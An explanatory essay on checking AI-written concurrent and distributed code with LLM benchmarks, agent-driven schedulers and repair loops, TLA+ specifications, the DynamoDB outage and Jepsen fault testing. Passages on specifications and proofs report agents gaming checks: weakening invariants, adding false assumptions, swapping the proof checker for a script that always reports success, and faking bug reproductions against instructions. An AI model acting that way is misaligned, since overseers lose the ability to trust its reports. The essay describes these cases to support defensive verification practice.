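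*CONCUR* counts the programs in the last column as wrong because the checker crashed or ran out of resources, even though they may be correct. If all of them were correct, GPT-5 and Claude would each have passed 93 of the 115 problems, and GPT-5's lead on the first attempt would disappear.

The researchers also inspected 115 of the 829 programs that had passed on the first attempt and judged 106 of them correct, a precision of 92%. Four of the other nine passed wrong values between threads. Two had no data races because their threads never interacted, in one case because each thread created its own copy of the object they were supposed to share. The inspection covered only passing programs, so it did not measure how many correct programs the checker rejected.

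A model's higher pass rate over three attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is correct. A reviewer using ordinary tests might not be able to tell, and similarity to a known solution is a poor indicator of correctness. Mistral 7B and GPT-5 had similar scores on a standard measure of code similarity (0.50 and 0.58), but their pass rates were 3% and 77%.

*CONCUR* probably overestimates how well models handle changes like the stock reservation. Its prompts explicitly ask for a concurrent program, whereas "reserve stock at checkout" doesn't mention concurrency. The tasks are also short textbook exercises with few threads, and the researchers excluded any that needed a database. On the other hand, the models couldn't run their code and correct it, which a coding agent would do.

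The models in *CONCUR* date from 2025 or earlier. *DRPBench* (2026) tested 15 models on a related skill, predicting data races in 1,003 programs by reading the code. A Gemini 3 model scored highest, at 75% on a measure that penalizes both missed races and false alarms. Most models scored below 60%. Results for newer models come mainly from agents that can run code and control its schedule.

### Agents that choose the schedule

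*REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 control over a thread scheduler. The agent first runs the program and records which threads access which variables. It then reads the relevant code, hypothesizes a bug and writes a plan that specifies the order of a few key steps. The scheduler tries to follow the plan and makes its other choices at random. If no failure occurs, the agent revises the plan or rejects the hypothesis.

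This method found a bug in Firefox's JavaScript engine that closely resembles the lost stock update. One thread removed the last block of compiled code, but before it set a flag to "none left", another thread added a block and set the flag to "some exist". The first thread then overwrote the flag with its outdated value, which disabled a safety check, and the program crashed at the next invalid memory access. The agent's first plan produced the overwrite but no crash, because the second thread corrected the flag before anything read it. A second plan also controlled the order of the memory accesses, and the program crashed.

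In all, REINS found six previously unknown bugs in two Mozilla projects, and developers have fixed three of them.

On a benchmark of 1,500 artificial bugs, REINS found 769 in five hours per program, while the best conventional tool found 731. Zhang and colleagues ran each tool only once, so the 5% lead could be partly luck. Random scheduling found 439 bugs, between the 413 and 489 found by two versions of PCT, so PCT's guarantee gave it no consistent advantage. Some of the bugs required variables to reach particular values through many switches between threads, and PCT's guarantee is weak for bugs that need many ordering constraints.

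The agent was also slow. On smaller programs, it took a median of seven minutes to find a bug, 100 to 1,000 times as long as the conventional tools. A team could run random schedules first and use an agent to look for the bugs they miss. In one set of programs, REINS found 68 bugs, including all 30 that random scheduling found.

REINS looks only for crashes, hangs and failed assertions (checks written into the code). Overselling causes none of these by itself, so REINS could detect it only if someone first added the stock invariant as an assertion.

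### Agents that repair concurrency bugs

Once a checker finds a failing schedule, an agent can try to repair the code and run the checker again. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop, called ConFixAgent. The checker, Java PathFinder, looks for a failure, and a program removes code that is unlikely to matter. A language model then has up to five attempts to propose a repair, and the checker tests each one.

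With GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024, ConFixAgent repaired 29 of 33 non-deadlock bugs and 4 of 10 deadlocks. Over five runs, it repaired 76% of the bugs on average, while SWE-agent, a general coding agent, repaired 40% with GPT-4. Newer models would probably do better. Li and colleagues left out bugs that Java PathFinder could not find, so these rates apply only to bugs that a checker can already find.

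The first proposed repair was correct for 28 of the 33 repaired bugs. Removing the checker's report from the prompt did not change the average success rate, but removing irrelevant code raised it from 62% to 76%. The checker therefore helped mainly by finding the failure and rejecting bad repairs, rather than by explaining the bug.

Rejecting bad repairs is important because both people and repair tools get these fixes wrong. Lu and colleagues found that many first fixes were incorrect, and that developers fixed 73% of the non-deadlock bugs without adding or changing locks. In experiments by Li and colleagues, an older repair tool fixed a lost update in a bank account but introduced a deadlock, and ConFixAgent changed one program's intended behavior by adding threads.

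Li and colleagues accepted a final repair after it passed a manual review and 100 runs under random scheduling. By the rule of three, 100 clean runs show only that the failure rate is probably below about 3% per run, and a 3% rate would be far too high for a shop. If the test is small enough, a completed search of all the orders within set bounds is better evidence.

Neither method penalizes unnecessary locks. An older tool used 39 locks to repair a sorting program, while ConFixAgent used 6. Both versions passed, but extra locks can make threads wait for one another under load. The team should therefore repeat the load test after a repair.

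## Writing a formal specification and checking the code against it

A formal specification precisely describes what a system may do and what must be true of it, in a language a computer can check. An engineer can write one before any code exists and include events that are hard to arrange in a test, such as a crash between two particular steps. A page or so of specification could expose the lost update and the double charge in the stock-reservation change, but not the overload from retries.

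### What a specification contains

TLA+, a specification language by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, describes a system through its variables, its starting state, the steps that can change the variables, and the properties the system should have. For the stock reservation, the variables are the units in stock, the units sold and, for each reservation r, how far it has got (`pc`) and the stock count it read (`seen`). This is the step in which a reservation writes the new count:

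```
Write(r) == /\ pc[r] = "checked"
            /\ stock' = seen[r] - 1
            /\ sold' = sold + 1
            /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![r] = "done"]
            /\ UNCHANGED seen
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", and a prime mark denotes a variable's value after the step. The first line allows the step only if the reservation has read the count and found a unit left. The other lines set the stock to one less than the count that was read, record a sale, mark the reservation as done and leave `seen` unchanged. The specification doesn't fix which reservation moves next, so every interleaving is possible.

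A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and a finite sequence of steps is enough to violate it. Most safety properties are invariants, such as "units sold plus units in stock equal the starting stock". A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every reservation ends in a sale or a refusal. Only a run that continues forever without the good event violates it. The engineer therefore has to add a fairness assumption, such as "a reservation that can take a step eventually does", or the checker will report a run in which the shop stops processing an order.

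TLC, the most widely used model checker for TLA+, searches the states that the specification's steps can reach. If it finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of steps that leads to the violation. A clean result covers only the configuration that the engineer chose, such as two reservations and one unit of stock.

A specification represents failures of other components as ordinary steps. To find the double charge, the engineer adds a step in which the payment service charges the card but its reply is lost, and an invariant that no order has more than one charge. TLC then returns a short sequence in which the shop retries and the service charges the card again. If the engineer doesn't think to include lost replies, TLC won't find the double charge.

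Many engineers struggle with TLA+ because it resembles mathematics more than programming, so AWS has been developing another language, P, since 2019. P describes a system as state machines that send one another messages. Brooker and Desai say most of Amazon's developers already think about their services this way. In P, the shop and the payment service would each be a state machine.

### The DynamoDB outage as a specification

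On October 19 and 20, 2025, a failure in DynamoDB, an AWS database service, disrupted AWS's Northern Virginia region for about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the failure to a race condition in the software that manages the service's DNS records, which translate its name into network addresses. AWS does not attribute the defect to AI-written code.

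A program called the Planner regularly creates a new plan, a list of the load balancers that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put plans into effect. The steps that matter for the race are:

1. **Plan.** The Planner creates a plan with the next number.
2. **Check.** An Enactor takes the newest plan and confirms that it is newer than the active one.
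3. **Apply.** An Enactor that has made this check makes its plan active.
4. **Clean up.** An Enactor that has applied its plan deletes all older plans.

The invariant is that the active plan still exists. Two Enactors, A and B, are enough to break it:

| Step | Event | Active plan | Existing plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | The Planner creates plan 2 | 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | A takes plan 2 and checks that it is newer than plan 1 | 1 | 1, 2 |
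| 3 | The Planner creates plan 3 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | B takes plan 3 and checks that it is newer than plan 1 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | B applies plan 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 6 | A applies plan 2 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 7 | B deletes all plans older than plan 3 | 2 | 3 |

Like the lost stock update, this failure comes from acting on an outdated reading. In the real outage, Enactor A was unusually slow because it kept retrying its updates, and its check was out of date by the time it applied the plan. The real Enactors deleted only plans much older than their own. With that rule, the failure takes more steps but is still possible, because the Planner can create many plans while A is waiting.

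When B deleted the active plan, DynamoDB's regional address lost all its IP addresses. The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so operators had to repair the system by hand. The four steps above don't reproduce this second problem, because AWS doesn't explain it in enough detail to model.

One repair is to make Check and Apply a single step, so that an Enactor compares the two plans as it applies its own. This guarantees that the active plan always exists, for any number of Enactors and plans. At the start, nobody has deleted a plan. Applying a plan can only raise the number of the active plan, so every plan that an Enactor has applied is at most as new as the active one. Cleaning up deletes only plans older than one already applied, so every deleted plan is older than the active plan. Such a statement, which holds at the start and which no step can make false,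 is called an inductive invariant.

A narrower repair would only forbid Enactors from deleting the active plan or applying a deleted one. This repair satisfies the invariant, but A can still replace plan 3 with plan 2 and direct traffic using an outdated list. Checking a second safety property, that the active plan's number never decreases, reveals this failure at step 6.

This specification is easy to write with hindsight, because the outage revealed that the gap between Check and Apply matters and that they should be separate steps. An engineer working before the outage might have combined them, since an Enactor normally finishes quickly, or left out the clean-up as housekeeping. In either case, TLC would have found no violation. AWS teams were already using P on parts of DynamoDB, according to Brooker and Desai, but AWS doesn't say whether anyone had modeled the DNS automation.

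### From a checked design to the code

Code can fail to follow a correct specification. A developer may misread the repaired design and again put the check and the update in separate steps, or an agent may separate them months later while tidying the code.

In trace validation, engineers add logging that records each step the code takes and the values of its variables. The model checker then determines whether the specification allows the recorded run. If it doesn't, either the code or the specification is wrong. AWS built a tool for this, PObserve, which compares logs from tests and production with a specification written in P.

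The method covers only recorded runs. If the repaired specification of the shop reduces the stock in one step, and the log has one entry per reservation, the agent's original code will conform to the specification as long as customers order one at a time. Exposing the fault requires logs from runs with overlapping orders, with the read and the write recorded separately.

Conformance tests run the code and compare its results with those of a trusted version. AWS's engineers used this method for Cedar, a language for access permissions. They wrote a version in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that this version satisfied certain security properties. They then checked the results of the production version, written in Rust, against those of the Dafny version.

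Engineers can also prove properties of the code itself. In Dafny, a programmer states what must be true before and after each function runs, and the verifier tries to prove it automatically, often with hints from the programmer. Verus and Kani prove properties of Rust code. AWS used Kani on the part of Firecracker, its virtual machine software, that separates a customer's machine from the host. In Lean, a person or an AI system writes the proof and a checker verifies it. According to Lean (2026), Microsoft verifies SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, by translating its engineers' unmodified Rust code into Lean.

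The assumptions behind such a proof need particular attention when the concern is system-level failure. Suppose someone proves that the reservation function reduces the stock by exactly one whenever a unit is left. If the verifier assumes that the function runs alone, the proof is valid, but the shop can still sell the same unit twice when two orders call the function at the same time.

### What AWS reports from practice

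Brooker and Desai describe about 15 years of these methods at AWS. When the storage service S3 moved to strong consistency, where a read always returns the latest write, its engineers modeled the new protocol in P and removed several design bugs before building it. Engineers also modeled the Aurora database's commit protocol and showed that a distributed commit could take one and a half network round trips instead of two without losing any safety property.

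Specifications also make engineers more willing to try risky optimizations, because they can check the changes first. AWS also used proof to support RSA encryption code that raised throughput on its own processors by up to 94%.

Brooker and Desai work at AWS and give no figures for engineers' time or for the bugs these methods missed, so their article doesn't show whether the effort is worthwhile elsewhere. They acknowledge that adoption is difficult because the tools are hard to learn and often lack friendly interfaces, and universities rarely teach even basic formal reasoning. AWS uses full proofs mainly for cases such as security boundaries, where a mistake would be very damaging.

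### How well language models write specifications

If the main obstacle is expertise, a coding agent might remove it. Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, tested whether language models can write TLA+ models of existing code. The benchmark has 11 systems, from a simple lock of about 200 lines to parts of databases and coordination services with several thousand. It scores a model in four ways:

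- **Syntax:** whether the TLA+ is valid, with partial credit for valid steps.
- **Execution:** the share of the model's steps that TLC can run without errors.
- **Conformance:** the share of the code's logged actions that the model reproduces correctly in trace validation.
- **Invariants:** the share of prepared properties that hold in the model.

Each model had five attempts per system, with up to three rounds of correction, and only the best result counted. The table gives results for the simple lock and for etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data on several machines in agreement. A dash means the model failed too early to receive a score.

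| System and method | Syntax | Execution | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock, GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Lock, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Raft, GPT-5 | 48% | – | – | – |
| Raft, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 25% | 8% | 69% |
| Raft, Claude Sonnet 4 translating the code statement by statement | 100% | 67% | 15% | 92% |

In the last row, the model satisfied 92% of the invariants but reproduced only 15% of the code's actions. A model that does very little has few chances to violate an invariant, so satisfying them is weak evidence unless the model also conforms to the code.

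The language models mixed Python into their TLA+, used mathematical symbols that the tools don't accept, and gave TLC inconsistent settings. Their TLA+ models violated 41.9% of the liveness properties but only 8.3% of the safety properties. The liveness violations often came from missing or wrong fairness assumptions. The language models sometimes reproduced textbook models and left out details specific to the system they were modeling. *ALIAS* (2026) raises a related concern about other benchmarks, which take their tasks from public TLA+ repositories, so a good score may partly measure recall.

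Results from 2026 depend heavily on the model and the tools around it. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models to write specifications from plain-language descriptions. With the best of four prompting methods, 8.6% of attempts passed TLC. The study is a poor guide to current agents because many of the models were small or old, and the zero scores under the other methods came partly from missing modules and conflicting directories.

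*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a coding agent writes the specification, records runs of the real code, and repairs the specification until it matches those runs. On five systems, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, it scored 100% on all four *SysMoBench* measures. The same agent working alone scored 81% overall. Giving it the official TLA+ tools raised that only to 82%, which suggests that the agent needed feedback from the running code more than it needed knowledge of TLA+.

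A smaller model, Haiku 4.5, scored 47% in the same setup. The researchers wrote the invariants for this comparison by hand, so the scores don't measure whether an agent can choose the right properties.

### Properties that check nothing

An agent that revises a specification until the checker reports success can make the check pass by weakening the specification, just as it can make a test pass by editing the test. It may also write a weak specification by mistake. For the stock reservation, an agent might propose the plausible invariant "stock never falls below zero", which the original, faulty code satisfies. When two customers buy the last unit, both reservations write zero, so the shop sells two units but the stock never becomes negative.

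The most direct way to detect such a property is to plant a bug that it should catch. The reviewer takes the repaired specification, separates the read from the write again, and runs TLC. "Sold plus in stock equals the starting stock" fails, as it should, but "stock never falls below zero" still passes, so it can't detect this defect. For the payment, the reviewer can remove the idempotency key and check that the property limiting each order to one charge fails. Someone other than the agent that wrote the properties should choose the bugs, since an agent that overlooked overlapping orders won't plant a bug that involves them. Old bugs are a good source. AI-written models in *SysMoBench* reproduced known bugs from earlier versions of five systems.

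An invariant can also hold because nothing happens. If a mistaken condition prevents every sale, all the stock invariants are trivially true. To rule this out, the reviewer adds a property that should be false, "the shop never sells anything", and checks that TLC finds a counterexample. TLC's coverage report can also show whether any sales occurred, because it lists the steps that ran during the search.

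The opposite error is a model that allows too much. In Specula's work on Kudu, a data storage system, the agent had to make its model accept a recorded run. It did so by changing the model to let a server overwrite the end of its log unconditionally, but this also let a delayed message erase committed data. Trace validation could not detect the error, because it checks only that the real behavior is possible in the model, but checking the model against an invariant did. Using both checks makes it harder for the agent to cheat, since loosening the model breaks invariants and tightening it rejects real runs.

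However, weakening an invariant is sometimes correct. Textbook Raft requires committed data to be on disk on a majority of machines, but MongoDB can deliberately report data as committed when a majority holds it only in memory. Specula found this decision in the code's history and replaced the rule with a weaker one. An agent could make much the same edit just to suppress a reported violation, so Specula requires evidence for each invariant, such as a commit or a developer's comment. A person still has to decide whether the evidence reflects a deliberate choice or an old mistake.

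Agents can cheat on proofs in similar ways. In *TLAPS-Bench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to prove properties of TLA+ specifications and caught three kinds of cheating. One agent added a false assumption, from which anything can be proved. Another relied on an intermediate statement that it had not proved. A third replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. The researchers then made the specification and target properties read-only, required a proof of every intermediate statement, and checked the final result on a clean machine with the original tools. A team that accepts proofs from agents needs the same safeguards.

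### The case against

The oldest objection to formal verification is the amount of work it takes. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a verified compiler whose proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. A specification without proofs is much shorter, but experts have typically needed months to write one for a large system, and any change to the code can make it outdated. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) still describes verified code as rare in production because it is expensive.

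A more fundamental objection is that a proof relies on assumptions about everything outside the verified code, and those assumptions can be wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs, found through review and testing, in three systems whose builders had proved them correct. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Most arose where verified code met unverified parts that did not behave as the proofs assumed. But none of the bugs were in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered, which supports verification, since protocol bugs are common in mature unverified systems.

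A model checker's configuration is also an assumption. MongoDB's specification for distributed transactions wrongly allowed one transaction to use two routers with different read times. Model checking missed the error because the configuration had only one router. An agent found it while Cheng and colleagues were preparing *TLAPS-Bench*. Small configurations expose many bugs, as they do in searches of thread schedules, but only if they include at least two of everything that can interfere.

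Finally, an ordinary specification contains no speeds or capacities, so the four-step model could not have shown the second phase of the AWS outage. DynamoDB had recovered by about 2:40 a.m., but the system that manages the physical servers of EC2, AWS's computing service, then had to renew its claims on a huge number of them at once. Renewals took so long that they timed out before they finished, which created more renewals. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and engineers ended it by limiting new work and restarting machines. A specification could state that every server eventually gets its renewal, but checking it would reveal the collapse only if it also included the number of servers, the time per renewal and the timeout.

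TLC can't detect the retry defect in the stock-reservation change for the same reason. Brooker and Desai acknowledge that metastable failures don't fit neatly into safety and liveness. For these failures, AWS increasingly simulates timing and load, sometimes reusing existing TLA+ and P models.

Requiring agents to prove their code correct may even make it perform worse. The Context's *Opus 4.8 One-Shots an Algorithm With Its Proof* (2026) relays one user's observation that agents forced to verify their work tend to write slower code, or code that ignores practical needs the specification leaves out. This is a second-hand anecdote, but it is plausible because simple code is easier to prove correct and a proof of correctness doesn't require the code to be fast.

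### Whether agents make it affordable

In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would change the economics of verification. He argued that proofs suit language models because made-up steps do no harm, since the proof checker rejects them and the model tries again. Evidence from 2026 largely supports his prediction about cost.

Specula checked 48 open-source systems, with a median of 3.7 hours and $57 in language model fees per system. It reported 249 bugs, 207 of them new. One was a deadlock that had been in a GCC runtime library for at least five years. The run that found it took about six hours of computing and an hour and a half of human review. On the five systems used for comparison, the agent working alone cost far less but found only 2 bugs, while Specula found 62.

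Cheng and colleagues report no false positives for Specula's latest version, because it reproduced every reported bug in the real code. The reproduction step was needed because only about half of the violations that reached it turned out to be real bugs. Most of the others came from errors in the specification, which the agent then repaired. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs the team reported to them. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the agent faked six reproductions by putting the running system into an illegal state, which its instructions forbade.

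Proof is also getting cheaper. In *TLAPS-Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of 70 properties (44%), and three attempts at each property cost $329 in total. The 44% figure understates what agents can do on typical specifications, because the researchers removed most of the tasks that agents could already solve. Agents also proved previously unproven properties of several database logging protocols. However, GPT-6.1 Sol proved nothing about ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service. GPT-6 Astra proved two of ZooKeeper's leadership properties by finding a simpler way to describe votes. A weaker model had earlier written about 13,000 lines without success.

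The largest effort so far works on compiled programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the code of 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to check for crashes. Claude proved that no input within set limits could cause a crash, and it found bugs that years of testing had missed. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is too much for anyone to read, but people can rely on the proofs without reading them if the checker is sound and the proved statement is the right one.

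The statement is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the guarantees apply to particular entry points, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a modeled processor and operating system. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions in a single program, so the stock-reservation code could meet them and still oversell.

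Making proofs easier to produce therefore answers the objection about effort better than it answers the other two objections. An agent can add lost replies, crashes and a second router to a specification in minutes, but someone has to notice that they are missing. For the stock-reservation change, a reviewer can leave most of the specification to the agent and read three short parts closely: the two invariants, the list of failures that the specification allows, and the number of reservations, servers and units that TLC tried.

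## Injecting faults and chaos engineering

A model checker can find the double charge in the stock-reservation change if the specification includes a lost reply. Fault injection tests the code itself under the same condition. The tester causes errors, delays, crashes or lost messages, usually in one component or a test cluster, and observes how the software responds. In chaos engineering, engineers experiment on a whole system, often in production. They predict that the system will keep working normally during a fault, cause the fault on a small scale, and check whether they were right.

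### Faults and what they expose

Different faults tend to expose different defects:

| Fault | How a tester can cause it | Typical defect |
|---|---|---|
| Error reply | A stand-in returns an error | Code that ignores the error, or retries when it shouldn't |
| Delay | A proxy holds a reply until after the timeout | Missing timeouts, and retries of work that is still running |
| Lost reply | A proxy delivers the request but discards the reply | Actions that happen twice |
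| Crash between two writes | The test kills the process after the first write | Half-finished changes, such as a payment without an order |
| Network partition | Firewall rules stop two groups of machines from communicating | Groups that accept conflicting writes |
| Power failure | The test kills the process and discards data not yet on disk | Writes confirmed before they were safe |
| Full disk | The test fills the disk | Incomplete files, and error handlers that need disk space themselves |
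| Clock jump | The test moves a machine's clock forward or back | Locks that expire early, and records in the wrong order |

The timing of a fault matters as much as its type. Hoverbear's *common safety pitfalls found by jepsen* recommends killing a server just as a network write begins, then checking after recovery whether the server saved the data. Random kills usually miss such moments. If a program spends 5 milliseconds of every second between two related writes, a tester needs about 600 random kills for a 95% chance of hitting that gap at least once, while a test that kills the process right after the first write needs only one.

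### How a customer pays twice

Suppose an order costs $20. The payment service charges the card, its reply gets lost, and the shop's retry charges the card again. The customer has paid $40, but the shop's database shows a single $20 payment and looks correct, so the test has to count charges at the payment service. It can do this with the kind of stand-in described earlier, which records each charge but withholds the first reply. The stand-in should record one charge per order, but with the agent's code it records two on every run.

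Waiting for the fault to occur naturally is much slower. If the network loses one reply in 10,000, a test with 1,000 orders has a 9.5% chance of losing at least one. At the same rate, a shop with 100,000 daily orders would double-charge about ten customers a day.

The test has to drop the reply, not the request. The shop times out in either case, but retrying after a lost request is harmless because no money has moved.

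The payment step is small enough to test completely. Each attempt can end in four ways: it succeeds, the service returns an error without charging, the request goes missing, or the reply goes missing after the charge. The shop stops trying after a success or a third failure, which gives 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 possible sequences. In 13 of them, the agent's code charges the customer more than once.

### Why the repair needs its own fault tests

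The usual fix is to send an idempotency key with each request, so the payment service recognizes a retry and returns the earlier result instead of charging again. With one key per order, none of the 40 sequences produces more than one charge.

However, in 27 of the sequences the shop gives up after three failed attempts, and in 19 of these the customer has paid. The key reduces several charges to one but doesn't show the shop that the charge exists. The shop has to record the payment's status as unknown, not failed, and check it with the payment service later. The invariant that no order has more than one charge still holds in these cases, so exposing the problem takes a second invariant, that every charge belongs to an order the shop treats as paid.

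An agent can also add a key in the wrong way. The table shows how many charges each of five versions of the code makes in three tests. In the crash test, the shop's process dies after the charge but before recording it, and a replacement process resumes the order. In the last test, a customer deliberately places two identical orders.

| Version | First reply lost | Crash after the charge | Two identical orders |
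|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct number of charges* | *1* | *1* | *2* |
| No key | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| New key for each attempt | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One key per order, kept only in memory | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Key made from the customer, item and price | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One key per order, saved before the first attempt | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the last version passes all three tests, but a reviewer skimming the diff would see an idempotency key in four of the versions. Jarmak recommends the same design for software that runs coding agents. Before a worker acts on an outside system, it saves the planned action with an identifier, so that a replacement worker can retry with the same identifier. To test recovery, Jarmak proposes killing the worker at five points, from before the work starts to after the result is safely stored.

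The payment service itself can also cause a double charge. If it looks up the key, finds nothing and then charges the card, two copies of a request that arrive together can both find nothing and charge the card. The same gap between reading and writing causes lost stock updates. To catch this defect, the test should also send the repeat while the first request is still in progress.

Code that suppresses duplicates can also block legitimate work. At the software company PostHog, new code correctly stopped thousands of duplicate workflow runs but also silently dropped legitimate steps, according to the company's *Workflow "Wait until condition" steps silently failing* (2026). Nobody was measuring how many runs the code filtered out, so the team learned of the problem from a customer.

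Retries have caused similar problems in database software. When Jepsen, a consultancy that tests distributed systems, tested the etcd database, it traced lost updates to a client library called jetcd, which could submit a transaction several times and report a committed transaction as failed. Another database, TiDB, lost updates because its automatic retries blindly reapplied conflicting writes.

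### Choosing among too many combinations

Most systems are harder to cover than the payment step. Suppose a system has ten services, and a tester can inject six faults into each at 20 different moments. That makes 1,200 single faults, which take 20 hours to test at a minute each. Testing every pair of these faults, roughly 719,000 in all, would take almost 500 days.

Past incidents can narrow the choice of which faults to inject. The blog emptysqua.re, which has notes from the April 2026 BugBash testing conference, mentions a published catalog of 104 concurrency bugs from four distributed systems. A tester can try to reproduce a known type of bug in another system.

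Lineage-driven fault injection, a method from the computer scientist Peter Alvaro, starts from a successful run and works out what the success depended on. Suppose server A stores an order and sends a copy to B, which sends a copy to C. Five faults are possible: the loss of each server's data after the copying, and the loss of either message. The order survives if any server still has it, so it disappears only if

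(A fails) and (B fails or message A→B is lost) and (C fails or message A→B is lost or message B→C is lost)

Of the ten possible pairs of the five faults, only the loss of message A→B together with the failure of A satisfies the formula, so the tester can run that pair and skip the other nine. If the order survives anyway, perhaps because A sent the message again, the run has revealed another route to success, which the tool adds to the formula before looking for a new combination. If the order disappears after the shop has confirmed it, the tester has found a bug.

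The method found bugs at Netflix, but the conference notes list two drawbacks. It needs detailed records of how each result came about, which most companies still don't collect, and it encourages engineers to add redundancy, which can itself be harmful. A further limitation is that it looks for faults that prevent a good outcome. In the double charge, the good outcome still occurs and the harm comes from the second charge, so the tester would have to define success as exactly one charge.

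At the same conference, Rohan Padhye of Carnegie Mellon University suggested measuring which orders of events the tests have covered. For every pair of event types, such as a server crash and the election of a new leader, the tester checks whether they have occurred in both orders. The tool Mallory uses this idea to steer random fault tests toward untested orders.

### Recording a history and checking it

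Mallory builds on Jepsen, a testing library that Kyle Kingsbury wrote to test whether databases behave as promised. According to Vitastor's *Small, but with transaction isolation* (2026), a Jepsen test needs a database, a client, a generator of random operations, a checker, and a "nemesis" that causes the faults. The clients run outside the database and record when each operation started, when it ended and what it returned. Afterwards, the checker determines whether a correct database could have produced this history.

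One common standard of correctness is linearizability, which means that concurrent operations appear to take effect one at a time, each between its start and its end. Suppose two employees correct an item's stock count while two other people look it up:

| Operation | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| A writes 20 | 0 ms | 40 ms |
| B writes 30 | 10 ms | 50 ms |
| C reads 20 | 60 ms | 70 ms |
| D reads 30 | 80 ms | 90 ms |

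Four operations have 24 possible orders, but here the times rule out all but two. Both writes ended before C started, and C ended before D started, so only the order of the writes is open:

- **A, B, C, D:** the count is 30 after both writes, so C should have read 30.
- **B, A, C, D:** the count is 20 after both writes, so D should have read 20.

Neither order of the writes is consistent with both reads, so the history is not linearizable. Two copies of the database that applied the writes in opposite orders could have produced it. Each read looks sensible by itself, so a test that checked only for sensible values would pass.

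This verdict depends on the times. If B's write had ended at 85 milliseconds instead of 50, the order A, C, B, D would explain every result. The same order would work if B's client had timed out, because a request without a reply may take effect much later or never. A test that recorded the timeout as a failed write would report a false error, because D would have read a value recorded as never written.

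Ten operations that all overlap have about 3.6 million possible orders. For transactions, Jepsen's checker Elle therefore infers which transactions must have come before others and searches for a cycle in those relationships. In the stock history, C's read followed by D's implies that B's write came before A's. If only one final value can stand, it also implies that A's write came before B's. A cycle represents this kind of contradiction.

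### What recent tests found

Choosing the wrong faults can make an unsafe system look safe. In *NATS 2.12.1*, Kingsbury (2025) tested JetStream, the part of the NATS messaging system that is supposed to keep every message it acknowledges. Ordinary crashes, pauses and network partitions caused no data loss in version 2.12.1, but simulated power failures did. In one run, NATS lost 131,418 of 930,005 acknowledged messages, about 14%.

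The difference comes from how computers write to disk. The operating system first keeps new data in memory, where it survives if the program crashes but not if the power fails. A program can force the data onto the disk, but by default NATS did so only every two minutes, while acknowledging messages immediately. Kingsbury simulated power failures with LazyFS, a file system that can discard data the program has not yet forced onto the disk.

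A single power failure can defeat the replication that is meant to cover this risk. Suppose two of three servers hold a message in memory, and NATS acknowledges it. One of the two loses power and restarts without the message. If the other is then slow or unreachable, the restarted server and the third server form a majority and continue operating without the message.

Damaged files did even more harm. Kingsbury changed single bits in data files or cut the files short on a minority of servers, and in one run NATS lost 679,153 of 1,367,069 acknowledged messages. The NATS developers responded to the power-failure problem by documenting the risk. The default is a trade-off because, according to the NATS documentation, forcing every message to disk reduces throughput to a few hundred messages per second.

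The test checked whether every acknowledged message could later be read. It did not check linearizability or message order, although NATS makes claims about both.

With a concurrent workload and a good checker, a Jepsen test can also find many bugs without injecting faults. In *Capela dda5892* (Kingsbury, 2025), 19 of the 22 issues in an unreleased programming environment occurred in healthy clusters. One 20-second run of 1,633 successful transactions contained 50 lost updates. Capela was an early prototype, so the number of bugs isn't surprising. A team should run the workload without faults first, since otherwise it may blame an injected fault for an error that happens anyway.

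### A database built with AI

*ParticleDB 1.1.4* (Kingsbury, 2026) comes close to a fault test of agent-written code. It tests ParticleDB, a database from Orkes that Jepsen describes as "built for and with AI", though that description doesn't specify how much of the code AI wrote. Kingsbury reports 96 issues, including crashes, deadlocks, lost data, rows that nobody could delete and dropped tables that came back. Most could occur with only one server and one client, without any injected faults.

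All but ten issues appeared fixed in the last version Kingsbury tested. That version still lost committed writes during normal operation in its default mode, and even its strictest mode allowed lost updates. Orkes says a later release fixes the remaining issues. ParticleDB's home page had advertised the database as "formally proven" with TLA+, but no specification was available during testing.

ParticleDB shows that a product can reach customers with defects that a generic workload exposes quickly. The result is weak evidence about whether AI writes worse databases than people do, because the test included no comparable human-written database. RavenDB, Dgraph and many other databases failed earlier Jepsen tests in similar ways, some also without injected faults.

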